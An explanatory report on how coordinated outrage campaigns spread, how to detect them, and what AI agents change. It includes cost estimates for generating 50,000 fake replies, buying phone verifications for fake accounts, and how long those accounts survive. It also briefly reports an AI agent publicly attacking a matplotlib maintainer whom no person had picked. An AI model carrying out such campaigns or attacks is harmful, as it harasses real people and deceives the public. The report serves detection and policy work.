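# AI agents and coordinated online outrage campaigns: how they spread, how to detect them, and which safeguards to set

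## What an online outrage campaign is, and how coordination differs from fakery

An online outrage campaign is an organised effort to direct many people's moral outrage at a chosen target, such as a person, group or company. Moral outrage is anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong, with a wish to blame or punish. For example, someone who is only annoyed when a parcel arrives late may be outraged to read that the courier firm cheats its drivers, and want the firm punished. People who feel this outrage often tell others about it.

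People ran such campaigns long before computers could hold a conversation, using message boards, closed groups, paid writers and crude automated accounts. A program built on a language model can now write the posts, run the accounts and choose when to post, which makes it harder to tell what is behind a wave of anger. People often use the terms for these things loosely, so it helps to define a few.

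A pile-on is many accounts attacking one target at about the same time. A successful outrage campaign produces a pile-on, but many pile-ons happen without anyone organising them. Brigading is when members of one community, such as a forum, descend together on another community, a stranger's comments or a shop's review page. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the word a little differently, for coordinated efforts to harass people into silence, often by mass commenting or repetitive messages. Unlike brigading, which involves real members of a community, astroturfing invents supporters to fake grassroots support for a cause, a product or a person.

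### Two questions about a crowd

The target of several thousand hostile posts usually wants to know whether they are "real", which can mean two things. The posts are coordinated if the accounts are acting together, rather than their owners having got angry separately. They are authentic if the people behind the accounts are who they appear to be. Posts can be coordinated, authentic, both or neither.

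| | Accounts are what they seem | Accounts are fake, or hide who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting separately** | A spontaneous pile-on: the lion-hunting dentist | A lone fake account: "A Gay Girl in Damascus" |
| **Acting together** | An openly organised boycott: the empty seats in Tulsa | A network of fake accounts: the operation run from Israel |

After news spread in 2015 that a Minnesota dentist had killed a lion on a trophy hunt in Zimbabwe, strangers around the world harassed him, some with death threats, and someone sprayed "lion killer" on a house he owned. Many people already detested big-game hunting, so nobody needed to organise their outrage.

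In June 2020, many teenagers used TikTok to organise a boycott of a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma. They reserved tickets and then dropped out, which inflated the expected attendance and left rows of seats empty. According to *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey of 125 papers by Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026), Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the teenagers for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because they used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users. The teenagers did mislead the rally's planners, but authenticity in this sense is about who is acting, and real people can deceive others too.

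In 2011, a post on the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus" reported that the blogger, Amina Arraf, had been abducted. Readers campaigned for her release until an American student in Scotland admitted that he had invented her. The people who joined the campaign were sincere, even though it was based on a false identity.

*Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel* (Gleicher, 2019), written by Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, describes a whole network of false identities. The company removed 265 accounts, Pages, Groups and events whose operators posed as locals and local news organisations, mostly in African countries, and published supposedly leaked information about politicians. Governments also use fake accounts against their own citizens. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) covers networks linked to ruling parties and governments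 in Cuba, Serbia and Bolivia that targeted the opposition.

Whether a crowd does harm is a separate question from whether it is coordinated or fake. Mannocci and colleagues point out that participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities to escape state surveillance, while some hate groups organise openly.

### What Meta forbids and what researchers can measure

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in July 2018 and soon defined it as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In October 2019 it narrowed the definition to operations in which fake accounts are central. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term for particularly sophisticated deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear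 authentic". Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that they "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", although its security page still describes such operations in much the same terms. The change matters for outrage campaigns because people who use a fake network to harass one private person may not be trying to influence public debate.

All these definitions of coordinated inauthentic behaviour exclude campaigns by real people, such as a few hundred who agree in a closed group to wreck a clinic's ratings. In 2021 Facebook added two categories that cover part of this gap. Coordinated social harm involves networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break the rules and cause harm, and coordinated mass harassment is organised harassment of individuals at heightened risk of offline harm. Other platforms use different criteria. Google and Twitter both labelled the Chinese propaganda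 effort known as Spamouflage an influence or information operation, while Reddit judged the same material poor and one-sided but not a breach of its rules.

Researchers outside the companies can see who posted what and when, but they generally cannot see the login records or phone numbers that might reveal one person behind fifty names. Many of them therefore measure only coordinated behaviour, meaning actions by several accounts that are too similar or too well timed to be independent, whether the accounts are real or fake. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) studied some 11 million tweets about the 2019 British general election. They labelled accounts as coordinated but declined to call them inauthentic, because the data could not show whether they were. They used that term only for a second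 collection, of state-backed accounts that a platform had already identified and taken down.

This approach can wrongly flag innocent crowds. Viral jokes, fan enthusiasm and breaking news all make people post alike at the same moment. Di Marco and colleagues call this organic synchronisation, where "organic" means that real people are acting on their own initiative. A detector's false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts or posts that it wrongly flags, and in a dispute over a real grievance, those false positives are the complainants. A finding that a hashtag was "coordinated" therefore does not show that anyone was fake.

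### Who does what in a campaign

The organiser chooses the target, frames the accusation and tells people where to go. Seed accounts post first, so that newcomers find a conversation already under way. These accounts may belong to the organiser's friends, or to the organiser under several names. Amplifiers, who have large followings, spread the accusation beyond the group where it began. Recruited strangers then do most of the posting, and they tend to know the target only through the accusation.

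Seeding works partly because people feel more outrage when they think others share it. In one of the experiments in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, participants felt more outrage at an act after learning that most earlier participants had condemned it. A handful of early accounts can create that impression. Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game world, grew in 2014 out of a blog post by a former boyfriend of the developer Zoe Quinn. Romano reported on chat logs that Quinn published as evidence that users of the message board 4chan had manufactured the affair. Keenan (2014) quoted a line from press coverage of the logs in which one participant wrote that "4-5 of us" had needed a few days to get supporters into the habit of rebuking their own side's insults, and that it was now "taking off". The remark shows people deliberately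 planting a behaviour for strangers to copy, though it concerns only one tactic and does not prove that five people started Gamergate.

People who copy an outraged post may not know that someone planted it. *Who's in the Gang?* (Weber and Neumann, 2020) uses a distinction from earlier research between three kinds of campaign. Orchestrated campaigns have central control and perhaps paid teams, cultivated campaigns have operators who infiltrate an existing movement, and emergent campaigns arise from a shared ideology. In a cultivated campaign, sincere activists help the operators without realising it, so their sincerity is poor evidence of who started the campaign.

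An online outrage campaign usually starts with an accusation that a named target has broken a norm. An amplifier repeats the accusation to people who lack the context, and they attack the target, first in comments and then through emails, phone calls and online reviews. When the reaction grows large enough for reporters to notice, they write about it. Their coverage spreads the accusation to readers who would not otherwise have seen it and pressures the target's employer to respond.

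Organisers often have some connection to the target. In *A First Look at Zoombombing*, Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020) studied public calls to disrupt online meetings and found that insiders with legitimate access, particularly students, had made 70% of the calls on 4chan and 82% on Twitter. These raids were done more for fun than as moral campaigns, but they too began with someone directing a crowd at a target.

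### A campaign without AI agents

In the late summer of 2017, Kids Plus Pediatrics, a Pittsburgh practice, posted a 90-second video on Facebook recommending the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The comments were all positive for three weeks, the practice's communications director, Chad Hermann, told the Los Angeles Times (2019). Then someone shared the video in a closed group of nearly 42,000 members critical of vaccines. About 10,000 hostile comments followed within eight days, and the practice's Google rating fell sharply from 4.6 stars. *A Call to Arms* quotes "Go get them on Yelp!" and "Flood the phonelines" from screenshots sent to the practice by sympathisers who had quietly joined such groups.

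According to the Press Herald, the 10,000 comments came from only about 800 commenters, roughly a dozen each. Five of the 800 were from Pennsylvania. Erdley (2019) traced the activists to 36 states and eight countries. Nobody seems to have checked every account, but what is known is consistent with committed people recruited through groups they already belonged to, and nothing in these reports points to a bot farm. It is less clear who gave the orders, if anyone did. Hermann spoke of people "coordinating attacks", but the doctor who ran the closed group said she did not encourage harassment.

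A smaller case suggests how much the sharing mattered. Dana Corriel, a New York doctor, drew thousands of hostile comments in 2018 when she announced that the flu vaccine had arrived. A month later she posted a photograph of herself after her flu shot and did not get the hateful comments. The Los Angeles Times suggested this was likely because nobody had shared the second post in the anti-vaccine groups.

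Gamergate allows a firmer check on whether participants were real, because researchers could compare its accounts with a random sample. *Measuring #GamerGate* (Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2017) found that participants' Twitter accounts had a median age of 788 days, against 522 for random users, and had more friends and followers. These look like established users who were drawn into the quarrel. The evidence is indirect, though, because the tweets date from 2016, two years into the affair, and the researchers had first removed accounts that behaved like spam. Silicon Republic's *25pc of #Gamergate tweets are from brand new accounts, research shows* (2014) reported an earlier count of 316,669 tweets over three days in October 2014, about a quarter of which came from accounts less than two months old. Probably some of those accounts were fake and some belonged to people who had joined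 Twitter for the fight. Even if all of them were fake, about three quarters of the tweets came from older accounts.

The participants' tweets did not sound especially angry either. A companion study, *Hate is not Binary* (Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2017), scored tweets for six basic emotions and found a reliable difference only in joy, which was lower in tweets from the Gamergate accounts. These accounts also wrote in capitals less often than other users. Anyone who looks for angry language or capital letters may well miss a campaign.

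### Bots, drafting tools and agents

A bot is an account that posts automatically. Older bots follow a script, in which the operator (the person or organisation that sets up and runs the bot) has decided in advance what it will post and when. A thousand such accounts tend to repeat one another, and this repetition gets many of them caught.

A person who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint, but picks the target, reads the text and posts it under her own name, is still expressing her own grievance, even if the wording isn't hers. Software that detects machine-written text might flag her post correctly, but a moderator couldn't tell from that flag whether she is genuine.

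An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching, writing and posting. The operator may give it only a goal, such as winning support for a petition. The model then chooses whom to answer, what to say and when to stop, within any rules set by the provider, the company that makes the model available. An agent usually acts through a persona, which is the name, history and manner it presents to others. Agents with lasting personas can also work together as a swarm, and Di Marco and colleagues cite evidence that agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

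A useful test is to ask who chose the target. A person chooses it for a scripted bot or a drafted post, but an agent may attack someone whom no person chose, as seems to have happened when one publicly attacked a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib. Automation is also distinct from fakery. An agent deceives no one if it states plainly what it is and who runs it, and a paid writer can deceive people without automation by posing as a worried local mother.

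### Why outrage is worth protecting

People need some way to say that a wrong has occurred, and outrage gives them one. *Morality in the anthropocene* nevertheless comes close to treating outrage itself as the problem. It argues that the urge to comfort victims and punish wrongdoers served small groups whose members depended on one another, but fits badly with a world of endless newsfeeds, where it is easy to exploit. *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet* argues that indignation shows a person's moral commitments, and so helps people find and keep companions who share them. Indignation can also force institutions to act. When women began describing sexual harassment and assault under the hashtag #MeToo in October 2017, investigations, resignations and prosecutions followed, some of them over conduct that colleagues had known about for years.

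Those posts named targets, spread through amplifiers and drew in strangers, much as the attack on the Pittsburgh doctors did. Mannocci and colleagues observe that the target of a boycott may consider it harmful while its supporters consider it justified activism. A platform or AI company that suppressed public anger whatever its cause would protect the people accused, whether or not they were guilty.

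## How outrage spreads among people

An organiser can post an accusation, but a campaign succeeds only if strangers pass it on and add their own attacks, as hundreds did against the Pittsburgh clinic. Psychologists have studied what moves people to join in, mostly using data from Twitter (now X), which used to be easy to get. They usually count words, likes and shares, and only rarely ask people what they felt.

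### Moral words and rival groups

Words that are both moral and emotional seem to help a post spread. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) used a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words to count each kind in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They classed words found in both dictionaries, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% more for same-sex marriage and 24% more for climate change, or about 20% on average. The increases multiply, so a tweet that would otherwise get ten retweets would get 12 with one such word and about 14 with two. Purely moral words made little or no difference.

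The researchers called this effect "moral contagion", and it can involve positive emotions as well as anger. When most people tweeting about same-sex marriage were celebrating it, positive moral-emotional words went with 92% more retweets and negative ones with 13% fewer. On climate change, negative words did better than positive ones. Moral wording seems to spread when it suits the mood of the people already talking, so an accusation should do best among people who are already angry about the subject. It also spreads mainly among people who share the author's politics. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words did more to win retweets from these people than from others.

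Mentioning political opponents predicts sharing much better than moral wording does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the political opposition, such as a rival politician's name, was associated with a 67% increase in sharing, compared with 14% for each negative word and 10% for each moral-emotional word. References to the poster's own side were not reliably associated with sharing. Posts that mentioned opponents also drew many more "angry" reactions on Facebook.

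The names and labels in these counts need not be insults. One of the most shared posts in the collection, from a liberal outlet, simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. Part of the 67% may therefore reflect interest in news about famous opponents, but not all of it can, because general labels such as "leftist" predicted sharing even more strongly than politicians' names did. The posts came from professional communicators in one country, mostly between 2016 and 2020. The results suggest that an accusation will spread further if the organiser can present the target as one of "them", but Rathje and colleagues did not study attacks on private individuals.

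### The dispute over moral contagion

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that the 20% figure would hold elsewhere. They reproduced it from the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of them, about COVID-19 and about the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The COVID-19 result disappeared once they controlled for factors such as the number of followers the tweet's author had. In the other four, the words were associated with less sharing or had no association with it.

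Some of those failures are stronger evidence than others. Three of the four collections held fewer than 10,000 tweets each, and one of these included only tweets that already had more than 1,000 retweets, so it is poorly suited to showing what gets a tweet retweeted. The fourth, with 151,035 tweets about #MeToo, is harder to dismiss.

Burton and colleagues then ran a deliberately absurd test, counting how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. Nobody thinks these letters make people share things, yet a higher count was associated with more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five the count predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did on their own. Longer tweets contain more of every letter, which may explain some of this. Still, the result shows that in a very large and noisy collection of posts, a meaningless quantity can pass the same statistical test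 as a meaningful one.

Members of the original team replied with more data. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues repeated the 2017 study on 849,266 new observations, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. They also pooled all the available results, which in the paper's preprint came to 27 studies by five laboratories. FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, a record of attempts to replicate the 2017 study, gives the pooled estimate as 13% more sharing per word, with a likely range of 6% to 20%.

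That counters the criticism that the effect disappears in new data, at least on average. But pooling many correlations cannot show that the words caused the sharing, so the point about X, Y and Z remains unanswered. The better estimate is 13% rather than 20%, though the effect is likely to vary a good deal from one subject to another.

Part of the variation may depend on who gets the blame. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, studied 189,872 posts about 105 controversies on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. In controversies about the conduct of individual officials, such as a police officer kicking a student, one more moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with 34% more reposts. In controversies about education policy, where people tend to blame rules and institutions, the increase was only 4%.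 In cases of gender-based violence, where people blame both individuals and society, such words were associated with 16% fewer reposts.

Chinese censorship complicates the comparison, because moderators are more likely to hold back criticism of institutions. If the pattern holds elsewhere, though, it is worrying for people accused by name, since an outrage campaign nearly always offers an individual or a company to blame. Li and colleagues also found that ordinary accounts gained more from moral-emotional wording than verified accounts did, so an accuser doesn't need any standing to benefit from it.

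### How likes teach people to express outrage

Good wording may help one post spread widely, but a lasting campaign needs people who keep posting. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues argue that people learn to express outrage from the rewards they get and from the behaviour they see around them. The researchers used 26,000 tweets from five public controversies to train software to recognise outrage, then ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines after a passenger was dragged off an overbooked plane.

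People can learn from likes and shares to express more outrage. When a user's outraged post gets more of them than usual, she expresses slightly more outrage the next day than she otherwise would. If the likes and shares for her outrage double, say from five per tweet to ten, the expected increase is 2% to 3%. Surprise seems to be what matters, since people expressed more outrage after getting more likes than their average for the past week. Getting fewer than usual did not reliably reduce outrage, perhaps because platforms display likes prominently, while people have to notice their absence for themselves.

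An effect of 2% to 3% is small. The researchers argue that it could add up over time or across a network, but they did not measure that. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, who may already have learned what their followers reward.

People also learn to express outrage by seeing others do it. Users whose networks were politically extreme expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and likes affected them less. One explanation is that they could already see from their feeds that outrage was normal. Another explanation, which the Twitter data could not rule out, is that outraged people choose to follow extreme accounts.

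To separate the two, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. For some, nine of the 12 expressed outrage, and for the rest none did. They then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to "post", and saw how many likes each choice got. In the first experiment, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by about five to one on their first choice, before they had received any likes, while people who had seen the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by less than two to one. The outraged tweets earned more likes, and both groups came to choose them more often.

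In the second experiment, the tweets that matched the feed got more likes, and people with the neutral feed learned to post neutral tweets. People can evidently learn restraint from likes too, when restrained tweets get them, but on real platforms outrage usually gets more.

Both experiments made learning easy by giving participants an incentive to collect likes, telling them to work out what their network preferred, and having them choose from tweets that other people had written. The results concern what people are willing to post, which may differ from what they feel.

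### How angry everyone else seems

In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they felt around the time they posted, and compared the answers with readers' impressions. Readers tended to think posters were angrier than they had reported. This also led people to overestimate how hostile political groups are to each other. Someone who scrolls through a pile-on may therefore believe the crowd is angrier than it is. If she then matches that tone, as people did in the simulated version of Twitter, the next reader will see a crowd that does sound angrier. No single study has followed this whole sequence, but each step has some support.

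Other people's condemnation can also change how someone feels, not just what they post. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* reports an experiment in which 102 students read six short accounts of wrongdoing. Some accounts came with a note that the vast majority of earlier participants had found the act "extremely bad", and others with a note that most had found it "not terribly bad". The harsher notes increased students' outrage and made them more willing to fine the wrongdoer, even though the experimenter had told them not to go along with the earlier opinions.

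The notes had a modest effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation in outrage, while the seriousness of the act accounted for about 33%. The notes did not increase disgust, reduce empathy, or make students less willing to tell the wrongdoer that he had dropped his wallet. A show of agreement can apparently make people angrier at an act they already dislike, but this experiment gives little reason to think it can make them furious about a harmless one.

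People can also take like and share counts as a sign that others agree. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study* covers research on how people use these counts to decide which threats deserve their concern. In experiments with nearly 1,500 people, the researchers changed the share counts shown with posts, and participants were more alarmed when the posts seemed popular.

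### Sharing without reading

An accusation can cause outrage even if it is false. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) compared reactions to news from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources, using more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets. Links from untrustworthy sources drew more "angry" reactions on Facebook. On Twitter, the odds that a response expressed outrage were on average 86% higher for these links. For both kinds of source, links that drew more outrage were also shared more. The researchers rated publishers rather than individual articles, so some of the "misinformation" was probably accurate.

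They also ran two experiments with headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false. In one, 730 people said how likely they were to share each headline. They were more willing to share the outrageous ones, about equally so whether true or false. In the other, 745 people judged whether the headlines were accurate, and outrage did not reliably make their judgments worse.

So outrage may lead people to share for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as showing where they stand, but it does not seem to make them gullible. The Facebook data fit this explanation, because links with more "angry" reactions also got more shares from people who had not opened them. But so did links that drew other emotional reactions, so sharing without reading is a problem with emotional news in general.

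The target of a false accusation may first want to publish a correction, which helps people who care whether the story is true and are willing to read about it. It may do little to stop people who shared the story to take a stand, some of whom never read the original. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that people caught sharing a false story can excuse themselves by saying that it was "outrageous if true".

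### What the feed adds

Platforms also decide which posts people see. Many rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger over each one. Angry replies count as engagement, so this ranking could favour posts that make people angry even if nobody at the company wants it to.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The ranked tweets were more emotional and more hostile to the user's political opponents, and they left users feeling worse about those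 opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked.

The comparison with recent tweets is useful because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system. Milli and colleagues found more hostility in the ranked list than the users' choice of accounts would have produced. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) also found, in a separate study titled *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, that the platform favoured emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

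Twitter has since become X and changed its systems, so these measurements may no longer describe it. A newer study of 715 American users, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), still found a mismatch between what the ranked feed promotes and the values users say they hold. It attributes the mismatch to engagement itself, which suggests the problem does not depend on one version of the software.

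Ranking probably also strengthens the effects of likes, because a post that more people see can collect more likes, and likes encourage its author to express more outrage. In this way a platform can affect how outraged its users sound without intending to. None of these audits followed users long enough to show whether a more hostile feed changed what they posted.

### Sharing, commenting and signing

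People can spread an accusation with one click, and those who do may do nothing else. In *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) studied 24,785 Change.org petitions and 1,286,442 X posts that linked to them. When the posts linking to a petition expressed more outrage, they got more likes and reposts, but the petition did not get more signatures.

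Petitions that people reposted more got more signatures, so outrage helped slightly by spreading the petition. But among petitions with the same number of reposts, those with more outrage had slightly fewer signatures, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Posts that used the language of action, shared identity or helping others got few or no extra reposts, but their petitions got more signatures.

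Leach and colleagues suggest that expressing outrage may satisfy people, so they feel less need to do more. But a calm petition that spreads as widely as an outraged one probably has another advantage, such as a popular cause, which could also explain why it gets more signatures. The finding that outrage brought no more signatures overall is safer to rely on, because it does not depend on comparing petitions that spread equally widely.

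A pile-on consists largely of comments, and outrage readily produces them. In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, Park, Bin and colleagues (2026) studied 397,897 YouTube videos that major news channels in South Korea and the United States published in 2024. They trained software to judge from the title and thumbnail whether a video condemned someone's morals. Videos that did so got more engagement of every kind, and the link was strongest for comments.

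| Increase that went with condemnation | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 4% | 94% |
| Likes | 16% | 128% |
| Comments | 73% | 204% |

These figures are upper limits because they compare a video scored as certain to condemn someone with one scored as certain not to, and most videos scored somewhere in between. The software also made mistakes, and the study cannot show that the condemnation caused the comments, since a serious scandal would attract both. Still, the same ordering appeared in two very different countries. The finding also suggests that when reporters pick up a campaign, a headline that condemns the target may bring a new round of comments.

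Posts on X in Japan show a similar pattern. In *From Detection to Characterization*, Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for ragebait, content designed to anger people to get attention. Their software flagged 6.42% of 17.4 million posts from 2022 and 2023. Compared with other posts, the flagged posts gained likes at about the same rate, reposts slightly faster, and replies and quote posts clearly faster. Anger appeared in 27% of replies to flagged posts and 4% of replies to other posts.

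Some of that contrast comes from the definition, since the software looked for posts likely to make readers angry. Ragebait is also hard to identify, and two people who judged the same 200 posts disagreed about more than a fifth of them. But replies and quote posts are still a better place than likes to look for growing anger, because a post with an ordinary number of likes may be starting a fight.

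### Where fake accounts could come in

Nearly all of this research is about how real people respond to posts, likes and numbers, all of which fake accounts can supply. Some of the experiments come close to testing whether fake accounts would have the same effect on a live platform, but this mostly has to be inferred.

**False likes.** In the imitation of Twitter, the researchers set the likes themselves and led participants to believe that they came from other people. Participants responded to these false likes. The experiments on share counts also used numbers chosen by the researchers. It is therefore reasonable to infer that bought or automated likes could encourage real people to post more outrage and make an accusation look more important than it is.

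False likes would probably have only a small effect on each person. Five of them would double the total for someone who usually gets five likes, but by the Twitter estimate this would increase her outrage by just 2% to 3% the next day. Someone who usually gets 5,000 likes would need 5,000 false ones for the same increase. If false likes work this way at all, they should have the most effect per like when spread over many small accounts, especially new ones whose owners are still learning what gets a response.

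False likes might matter more through their effect on ranking. If a platform counts them as engagement, a few early likes could put an accusation in front of many real people. The ranking audits did not test this. A platform can also ignore likes from accounts it recognises as fake.

**False norms.** A group of fake accounts could fill a discussion with outrage so that newcomers think it is the normal way to talk there. In the experiment, a feed of just 12 tweets changed what people chose to post first. The boast in the Gamergate chat logs described much the same method, done by hand. But the participants in the experiment knew nothing else about their network. Someone who has spent years in a community already knows how its members talk, so a dozen strangers would probably influence her less. Fake accounts should therefore have the most influence where people have no history together, such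 as under a new hashtag or in the comments on a stranger's post.

**False consensus.** Fake accounts could also make it look as if nearly everyone condemns the target. The experiment with the 102 students tested the effect of this belief and found a small increase in outrage and willingness to punish. It used a written summary of other people's opinions, which may be more or less persuasive than hundreds of separate posts. The students had no reason to doubt the summary, whereas people who suspect that a crowd is fake may discount it. But readers already tend to overestimate how angry other people are, so the fake posts might not need to sound very angry.

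Two of the comparisons in the study of misinformation used links that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to stir up division in American politics, had posted in 2017 or earlier. Even among these links, the ones from untrustworthy sources provoked more outrage. This shows that an influence operation can find material that angers real people. But the researchers measured reactions to the links without separating out what the agency's own accounts contributed, so the study does not show how much less anger there would have been without the fake accounts.

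## What AI agents change: cost, variety and coordination

An organiser needs only accounts to fake likes, but faking a norm or a consensus also requires posts that fit the conversation well enough to pass as genuine. People used to have to write those posts. A language model can now write them, tailor them to different readers, answer anyone who objects and plan what to post next, all at very low cost. Organisers still need accounts that the platform doesn't remove and real people who will read and share the posts, and both remain scarce.

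### The cost of 50,000 replies

Suppose an organiser wants 500 accounts to each post 20 replies a day for five days, or 50,000 replies in total. At a minute per reply, human writers would need about 833 hours, or about 21 people working eight hours a day for five days. At $10 an hour, this would cost about $8,300.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. If the model reads 2,000 tokens for each reply (its persona, its instructions and the thread it is answering) and writes 100, or about 75 words, the campaign's 50,000 replies would require reading 100 million tokens and writing 5 million. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the small model of that name at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, so the replies would cost $12.50 in total. OpenAI charges the same for its small model, GPT-6 Luna. The Chinese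 company DeepSeek charges 1 yuan and 4 yuan outside peak hours for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), for a total of 120 yuan, or about $17.

More capable models cost far more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50. An agent may also use more tokens than I assumed for a simple reply, because it might first read the target's old posts or reason about tactics. The table therefore includes a second estimate with ten times as many tokens.

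| Model | 2,000 tokens read and 100 written per reply | 20,000 read and 1,000 written per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $12.50 | $125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | about $17 | about $170 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,250 | $12,500 |

At the top of that range, the agents would cost more than the 21 people. But a 75-word angry reply doesn't need the best model, and an organiser could have an expensive model plan the campaign while a cheap one writes the posts. Companies also give large discounts on text that a model reads repeatedly, such as a persona. The figures exclude the software, the time of whoever sets it up, and the cost of disguising where 500 accounts connect from.

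Crude automation was already cheap, however. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a test by a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, which buys fake engagement on its own posts to see whether platforms detect it. In late 2025 the centre paid €121 for what turned out to be 17,442 comments on its test adverts. At that rate, 50,000 comments would cost about €350, including the use of the accounts. This understates the usual price, because the sellers delivered more than three times the expected number of comments on Instagram, but few organisers would have found even several times that price too expensive.

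So the larger change is that an organiser can now pay for agents that read an objection and answer it, whereas old spam accounts post in bulk. An analysis by the company Cyabra, included in a report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, found newer fake accounts using AI-generated text and pictures to blend into existing conversations.

Agents also remove the need to find people with a grievance. The people who attacked the Pittsburgh clinic were already angry about vaccines and were apparently unpaid. Volunteers like these cost less than any model, but an organiser has to find them and persuade them to act. With agents, an organiser could attack someone even if no community is angry with them.

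### Accounts, followers and attention

Most platforms send a code to a phone number when someone opens an account. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards rent out numbers to receive that code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the price of these phone checks on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Phone checks for 500 accounts on X would cost about $50.

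Prices vary by country too. The average was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. An organiser can often avoid the higher price by using a Facebook account registered in one country to post about another.

These are asking prices, not records of what buyers paid. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* gives more weight in the averages to offers with more phone checks in stock. The checks also often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to register American accounts on Facebook, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, an organiser would need about 2,400 attempts to get 500 accounts. At ten cents an attempt, that would still cost only $240, even if the vendor charged for failures.

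Keeping the accounts is harder. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement, identified 30,011 accounts that delivered it, and checked those accounts five weeks after the purchase. X had removed 82% of them, YouTube and Bluesky 55% each, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. The average removal rate across the seven platforms tested was about half, up from 13% in 2024. An organiser who lost accounts at these rates would have 90 of the original 500 left on X and 480 on TikTok.

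A five-day campaign could be over long before that, though, and a check at five weeks doesn't show how many accounts lasted the first week. The accounts in the test also belonged to businesses that sell engagement to anyone, which probably makes them easier to spot than accounts that each keep one persona and take part in one quarrel. On the other hand, Facebook and Bluesky suspended the researchers' automatically created accounts as soon as they were open, so an organiser may struggle to start on some platforms.

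An account that survives still needs readers, and a new one has no followers. Vendors sell followers, but a bought follower is unlikely to pass an accusation on to real friends. Organisers can also pay for adverts. The Riga researchers spent €130 running adverts from purchased fake accounts and got 206,234 views and 200 likes. This was very cheap exposure if the viewers were real people, but only about one view in 1,000 led to a like.

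### The case for worrying about swarms

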